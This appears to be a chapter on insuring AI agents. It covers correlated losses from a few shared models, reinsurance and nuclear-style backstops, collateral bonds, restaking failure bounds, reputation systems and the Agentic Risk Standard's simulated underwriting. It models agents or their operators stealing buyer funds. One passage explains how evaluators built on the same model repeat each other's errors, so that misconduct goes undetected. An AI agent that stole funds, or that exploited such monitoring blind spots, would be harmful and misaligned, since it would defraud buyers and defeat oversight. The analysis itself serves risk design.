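An insurer can promise far more money than it holds because its customers rarely all make large claims in the same year. Customers who insure AI agents might. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a defect in one model could lead to claims from thousands of policyholders. Security bonds can also lose value together if operators deposit the same token. A market can also come to depend on a few agents with good reputations.

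### A thousand operators and one fault

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, and each has a 0.5% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The insurer expects five losses a year, which cost $5 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is

√(1,000 × 0.005 × 0.995) ≈ 2.2 losses,

so a year three standard deviations above average costs about $12 million.

Now suppose that all 1,000 operators use the same model, and that the only danger is a fault in it that strikes them all once in 200 years. Each operator still has a 0.5% chance of losing $1 million in any year, and the average cost is still $5 million a year, but a year when the fault strikes costs $1 billion.

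The insurer needs enough capital to survive the bad year, and investors want a return on it. If they ask for 10% a year, the $7 million needed above average losses in the first case adds $700 to each operator's premium. In the second case, the insurer needs $995 million above average losses, which adds $99,500. Hardly any operator would pay more than $100,000 a year to insure against a one-in-200 chance of losing $1 million.

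Real portfolios will contain both kinds of risk, and an insurer can learn little about the mixture from past claims. If each operator has a 0.4% annual risk of its own and a 0.1% annual risk from a shared fault, the insurer pays about four claims in an ordinary year. There is a 99% chance that the shared fault will not occur in ten years, during which the portfolio would look well diversified.

Spreading customers across several models helps, but three is still a small number. If a third of the operators use each model and the models fail independently, a fault in one model costs about $333 million instead of $1 billion, and a fault occurs in any of the three about once every 67 years.

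Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at a model provider. This protects the insurer but leaves operators without cover when such a failure hits them all at once. The exclusion is also hard to apply without detailed logs, which are needed to establish whether the model or the operator's own set-up caused the loss. An insurer could instead cap its total payout for any one shared fault. With a cap of $50 million, each of the 1,000 operators would get $50,000 towards its $1 million loss.

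A premium that included the cost of capital would give operators a reason to choose less common models. An operator that is the only one using its model adds almost nothing to the losses in the billion-dollar year. Even if that model were four times as likely to fail, the expected loss would be $20,000 a year, far less than the $99,500 that the popular model adds in capital costs.

A shared fault can also impair the evaluators meant to detect misconduct. *AgentCity* concedes that agents repeating a task to check one another tend to make the same mistakes if they all use one model. In the earlier example of three reviewers who are each wrong 10% of the time, identical errors would raise the share of wrong verdicts from 2.8% to 10%. The share of misconduct that is proven could therefore fall just when misconduct becomes more common.

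### Reinsurance and public backstops

Insurers pass on part of their largest risks to reinsurers, usually in layers. In the example, the insurer might pay the first $12 million of a disaster and reinsurers the next $188 million. Another $100 million could come from a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. A reinsurer can take on such a risk more cheaply than a specialised insurer because it also covers risks unrelated to faulty models, such as hurricanes and earthquakes. But a reinsurer that backs ten insurers of AI agents may be exposed to the same model through all ten.

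These layers add up to $300 million and leave $700 million uncovered. Private investors who want a 10% annual return would charge $70 million a year to cover that amount. A government can borrow or raise taxes after the disaster, so it doesn't have to set the money aside. If it charged only the average cost, it would collect $3.5 million a year, or $3,500 per operator.

Trout and colleagues think private markets could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover beyond that. They want the arrangements in place beforehand because insurers abruptly withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which froze large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments intervened. In their worst case, which is only a rough scenario, an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage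 costs the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers withdraw again.

Nuclear power offers a precedent for the remedy. American electricity companies would not invest in reactors until insurance limited their possible losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy the private cover then available, $60 million, and committed the government to pay up to $500 million more. It also capped liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Amendments in 1975 began to replace the government's share with contributions that the owners of every reactor must pay after a serious accident at any plant. Private cover and these contributions now total roughly $16 billion.

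Such contributions give every plant owner a reason to worry about safety at the other plants. If 1,000 operators of AI agents each promised up to $100,000 after a disaster, they would have a pool of $100 million without depositing anything in advance. But while the other owners can still pay after an accident at one reactor, a fault in a shared model hits all the contributors in the same week. Many operators would also have few assets. A pool of model developers would be more reliable because they have more money and their models are less likely to fail together. However, a pool with three main members spreads the risk very little.

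A cap on liability also has a drawback. Once the damage reaches the cap, any further damage costs the company responsible nothing, just as it would cost nothing to an operator that has run out of money. Free public cover would also remove the price difference between common and uncommon models. A government could preserve that difference by charging more for agents that run on the most widely used models.

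### Bonds that lose their value together

A bond is safer than an insurer's promise in one respect, because the operator has already deposited the money. But the bond's value can fall. Suppose a marketplace accepts bonds in its own token, and each operator deposits $1,000 worth to do the supplies job. If theft becomes profitable once the bond is worth less than $800, then a fall of more than 20% in the token's price makes theft profitable for every operator at the same time.

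The fall in the token's price can then reinforce itself. A few thefts make buyers leave, which lowers demand for the token. Victims who receive forfeited tokens sell them, and the price drops again. Each drop makes theft more attractive to operators who had so far been honest.

A stablecoin avoids most of this loop because its price doesn't depend on the reputation of one marketplace. It can still lose value for other reasons. USDC fell below 90 cents for part of a weekend in March 2023 after a bank that held some of its reserves failed. At 88 cents, a bond of 800 USDC would be worth $704.

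The marketplace could demand more collateral whenever the price falls. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed settlement system for trade between agents, points to securities clearing houses, which have long controlled risk by combining graded deposits with funds they hold back. But such a demand reaches all operators at once, when they are most likely to be short of cash, and an operator who already plans to steal will ignore it. The marketplace therefore needs the power to stop new jobs and lower spending limits until the collateral arrives.

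### One deposit behind several promises

Operators can save money by pledging one deposit to several services. On Ethereum this is called restaking, and EigenLayer is its best-known provider. A validator's deposit, which already secures the blockchain, also serves as collateral for the validator's honesty in other tasks. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) notes that restaking links the ways those services can fail.

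Durvasula and Roughgarden (2024) worked out how far a failure can spread in *Robust Restaking Networks*. In one of their examples, with dollar amounts added, three operators each deposit $1,000, and three services each rely on a different pair of them. Both operators in a pair must collude to corrupt their service, which earns them $1,000 and costs them $2,000 in deposits. If all three operators collude, they gain $3,000 and lose $3,000, so no attack makes a profit. But if one operator loses its deposit through a software error, the other two can corrupt all three services, gaining $3,000 and losing only $2,000.

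The cure is a safety margin. Suppose that for every group of operators able to corrupt some set of services, the group's deposits are at least 1 + γ times what it could gain. If a share ψ of all deposits suddenly disappears, then the share lost in total, including everything that later attackers forfeit, is less than

(1 + 1/γ) × ψ.

With a 10% margin, a sudden loss of 0.1% of deposits ends in a loss of at most 1.1%.

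To prove the formula, let D be the deposits lost in the shock, B the deposits of those who attack afterwards, and π their gain. They attack only if π > B. Before the shock, the attackers and the operators who lost D could have carried out the same attack together, so the safety margin requires (1 + γ)π ≤ B + D. Combining the two inequalities gives (1 + γ)B < B + D, so B < D/γ. Adding the original loss D gives the formula. The same limit holds for a chain of attacks, each made possible by the one before.

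| Safety margin | Most that can be lost after a 0.1% shock | After a 5% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1% | Everything |
| 10% | 1.1% | 55% |
| 50% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 100% | 0.2% | 10% |

Durvasula and Roughgarden also show that no better general limit exists, and that without a margin even a tiny shock can wipe out all the deposits. Suppose two operators with deposits of $1 and $999 secure a service, and an attacker who controls all the remaining deposits can gain $1,000 by corrupting it. If the $1 deposit disappears, the other operator can corrupt the service alone, gaining $1,000 and losing $999.

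The result assumes that attackers always forfeit their whole deposit. If buyers can prove misconduct only 80% of the time, an attacker whose deposit is 10% above the gain expects to lose only 88% of that gain, so the margin disappears. Restoring a 10% margin would require deposits 37.5% above the gain. The model also assumes that the gain from each attack is known, which is optimistic for agents that handle a different sum on every job.

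The shock in the model removes some deposits and leaves the others intact, whereas a fall in the token's price shrinks all of them. With a 10% margin, a price fall of just over 9% uses up the margin everywhere, and the formula no longer gives protection.

The margin also has to hold across the whole network. *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) notes that the deposits one service needs can depend on any number of other services. A marketplace for purchasing agents could therefore do everything right and still lose its protection because an unrelated service accepted the same deposits too freely. Durvasula and Roughgarden offer a local version of the guarantee for a group of services, but it protects only deposits that back nothing outside the group and covers only attacks in which every participant adds to the profit. For the supplies job, a separate bond is easier to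 check and costs little in interest.

### Reputation that compounds

Reputation creates a different kind of dependence, because a good record brings in more work, and more work brings in more good reviews. *AgentCity*, which proposes a system where AI agents write rules for their own economy, calls this a flywheel and says it should make agents specialise. The system's rules favour established agents when awarding jobs and setting pay.

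An agent's reputation ρ runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. After each job it moves part of the way towards the score for that job. When agents bid for a job, each bid receives the score

0.6 × ρ × (match with the required skills) + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget).

Suppose the budget for the supplies job is $60. A leader with a reputation of 0.9 and a newcomer with a reputation of 0.5 both have all the skills the job needs. If the leader asks for the full $60, its bid scores 0.54, and the newcomer has to ask for less than $24 to score higher. If the leader asks for less than $36, the newcomer can't win even by working for nothing.

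The system then multiplies the pay by between 0.75 and 1.25, depending on reputation. Before fees, the leader receives 1.2 × $60 = $72 for a job the newcomer would have had to do for under $24.

Some of this advantage is useful, because the leader has more future income to lose by stealing. But Gatta and colleagues showed that more business can also increase the temptation to steal when an operator cares little about the future. The extra pay may also be unreliable. It comes from a common treasury, which under the default settings takes in $51,000 a month and pays out $98,700. Part of the treasury's income comes from paying less to agents with poor records, and that income shrinks as the leaders take over the work. Cutting the bonus would weaken the deterrent for all the leading agents at once.

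*AgentCity* limits concentration so that no single agent can get more than about 63% of the jobs in a market with at least 15 agents. The same rule would let two agents share nearly 90% of the jobs in a large market. The rule applies to agents, not to the underlying models, so a market could satisfy it even if every agent ran on the same model.

The rule for updating reputations comes from *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which included two checks that *AgentCity*'s bidding formula lacks. Agents lose points for each job they already have, and the system draws the winner at random, with better odds for higher scores. Under that lottery, an agent scoring 0.30 would beat one scoring 0.54 about 44% of the time. This gives newcomers a chance to prove themselves, but it also means buyers get the weaker agent more often.

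*AgentCity* reports no results, since its experiments were still running in April 2026. The main experiment has 200 agents and 200 rounds. Halfway through, the researchers remove 20 agents with high reputations, which should test how far the economy depends on its leaders. At the same moment, they also add 15 hostile agents and make one finished project fail, so it will be hard to tell which shock caused any damage.

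Simulations of other markets give different results for how badly newcomers fare. *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019) simulated a new firm competing with an established one, each using an algorithm to learn what customers wanted. In one set of runs where the established firm began with a better reputation, the newcomer's average market share ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on the algorithms. The newcomer did worst with an algorithm that experiments in early rounds, because the experiments drove customers away while its reputation was still weak.

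In a simulation of *Holos* (2026), a system for organising large numbers of agents, an excellent newcomer quickly overtook mediocre agents that had arrived earlier, while a weak newcomer's rating soon collapsed. A head start therefore need not last if the system can measure ability quickly, which is easier in a simulation than in a market where buyers take weeks to notice a missing printer. The excellent newcomer also ended up with far more of the work than any other agent, so the market was no less dependent on a single agent than before.

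Reputation systems can also reward size. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that agents edit together, lets old reputation fade and caps each agent's voting weight, but acknowledges that agents with more computing power can take part more often and so earn more reputation. An operator of purchasing agents could gain the same advantage by running more copies.

### The Agentic Risk Standard

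Proposals that combine several instruments usually leave open who pays whom and when. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, fill in those details with the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for payments, collateral and claims. Two of them work at t54.ai, which publishes the code. The standard separates the agent's fee from the money that the agent handles. In their example, a user named Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

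1. **Agreement.** Andy offers a fee of $0.50, the agent asks for $2, and they settle on $2. Both sign the terms, and every later step refers to a cryptographic fingerprint of them.
2. **Escrow.** Andy's side locks the $2 fee in escrow.
3. **Underwriting.** The agent asks an underwriter, who plays the part of an insurer, to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and asks for $1 of collateral.
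4. **Collateral.** Andy pays the premium, and the agent's side locks up the $1. If either refuses, the job can continue only if Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk.
5. **Execution.** The system releases the $10. The agent changes the money and submits the bank's receipt.
6. **Evaluation.** An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the agent succeeded, it gets its fee and its collateral back. If not, Andy gets the fee back, and the agent may lose the collateral.
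7. **Claim.** If Andy lost money in a way the policy covers, the underwriter pays him up to the policy's limit.

Simple jobs such as writing a report need only the escrow. The other steps are for jobs where the agent handles money before anyone can check the result, such as the supplies job.

These rules protect Andy well, but the sums in the example would not deter a thief. In the same proportions, the operator in the supplies job would deposit $100. If theft were proved 80% of the time, a thief would expect to lose $80 of that deposit, so stealing $700 would still bring in $560 more than earning the $60 fee. The buyer pays the premium, so a high premium hurts the operator only if it drives buyers away. The standard lets the underwriter demand more collateral or refuse the job, and most of the deterrence depends on how well the underwriter uses that power.

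Hua and colleagues tested the rules on 5,000 simulated jobs. The average job had a 15% chance of failing and losing all the user's money. The underwriter charged

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ),

where p is its estimate of the chance of failure, M the money at risk, D the collateral and λ the loading for costs and profit. Users bought cover if the premium was lower than the loss they expected. Operators became less willing to deposit collateral as the amount rose, from a 90% chance when it was negligible to 10% when it equalled the money at risk. If an operator refused, the user went ahead without cover half the time.

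| | No loading | 100% loading |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs where the user chose cover | 44.6% | 12.6% |
| Fall in users' average loss | 61% | 24% |

Users got the most protection when the underwriter charged no loading, but it then finished with a deficit of 1,412 and could not stay in business. A 10% loading produced a surplus of 3,419, and the largest surplus, 9,431, came at 60%.

The 61% figure makes the system look better than it was because it leaves out the premiums that users paid. Failures also fell by 12–23% because some jobs never went ahead after an operator refused to deposit collateral. Operators did not become more careful, since the simulation gave each one a fixed chance of failure.

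In runs where the underwriter overlooked every risky job, it charged too little, 82% of users chose cover, and its deficit reached 67,483. Low prices and a rising number of customers can therefore mean that an insurer is underestimating its risks. An error in the formula for p affects every policy that uses it, much like a fault in a shared model.

Each job in the simulation succeeded or failed independently, so there were no shared faults. The average job involved about $112. Without counting any collateral, the underwriter's largest surplus would have covered 84 average failures, less than 2% of the 5,000 jobs. One bad update to a popular model could easily cause that many failures.

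### Insuring a bond

An operator who cannot afford an $800 bond might ask an insurer to post it or to reimburse the operator after a forfeiture. As with a surety, this protects the buyer but removes most of what the operator would lose by stealing. If the insurer cannot recover the money from the operator, the only penalty the operator can face for theft is a higher premium next time.

Let h be the share of the bond B that the insurer covers, and let x be the extra premium per job that the operator pays for ever after a proven theft. If the operator discounts income by r from one job to the next, the deterrence condition becomes

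p × [(1 − h) × B + x / r] > G.

Without insurance, h and x are both zero and the bond has to exceed $800, as before. With full insurance, the first term disappears, so the deterrent has to come from the premium instead of the bond. At a discount rate of 1% per job, x then has to exceed $8, because $8 a job forever is worth $800 today.

An insured bond deters theft less than a cash deposit does, because an operator can walk away from a future premium but not from money already on deposit. If a thief can return under a new name and pay the normal premium after ten jobs, the extra charge needed to deter theft is about $84 a job. That is more than the $60 fee, so the thief would find other work instead of paying it. An insured bond is in effect a reputation with the insurer, and it deters theft only if the insurer can recognise the operator later and other insurers learn what happened.

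The premium formula that Hua and colleagues use in their simulation does not account for who would bear the loss of the collateral. For a $1,000 job with a 2% chance of total loss and a 40% loading, the premium is $28 without collateral and $5.60 with $800 of collateral. But an operator who stands to lose $800 of its own money is less likely to steal than one whose collateral another insurer will replace. The underwriter should therefore find out who would bear that loss before offering the lower price.

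A discount for a good record raises a similar problem. A marketplace might accept a $300 bond from an operator who would also lose at least $500 in future work by stealing. If the record is fake, the operator has only the $300 to lose, which is too little to deter theft. An insurer that relies on the same record will also undercharge the operator, so one fake record makes both the bond and the premium too low.

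It is safer to make the operator deposit slightly more than $800 of its own money and to insure only losses above that. An operator with $300 can't deposit that much for the full job. But with a $100 spending limit, it needs to deposit only a little over $50, and an insurer can cover its honest mistakes.
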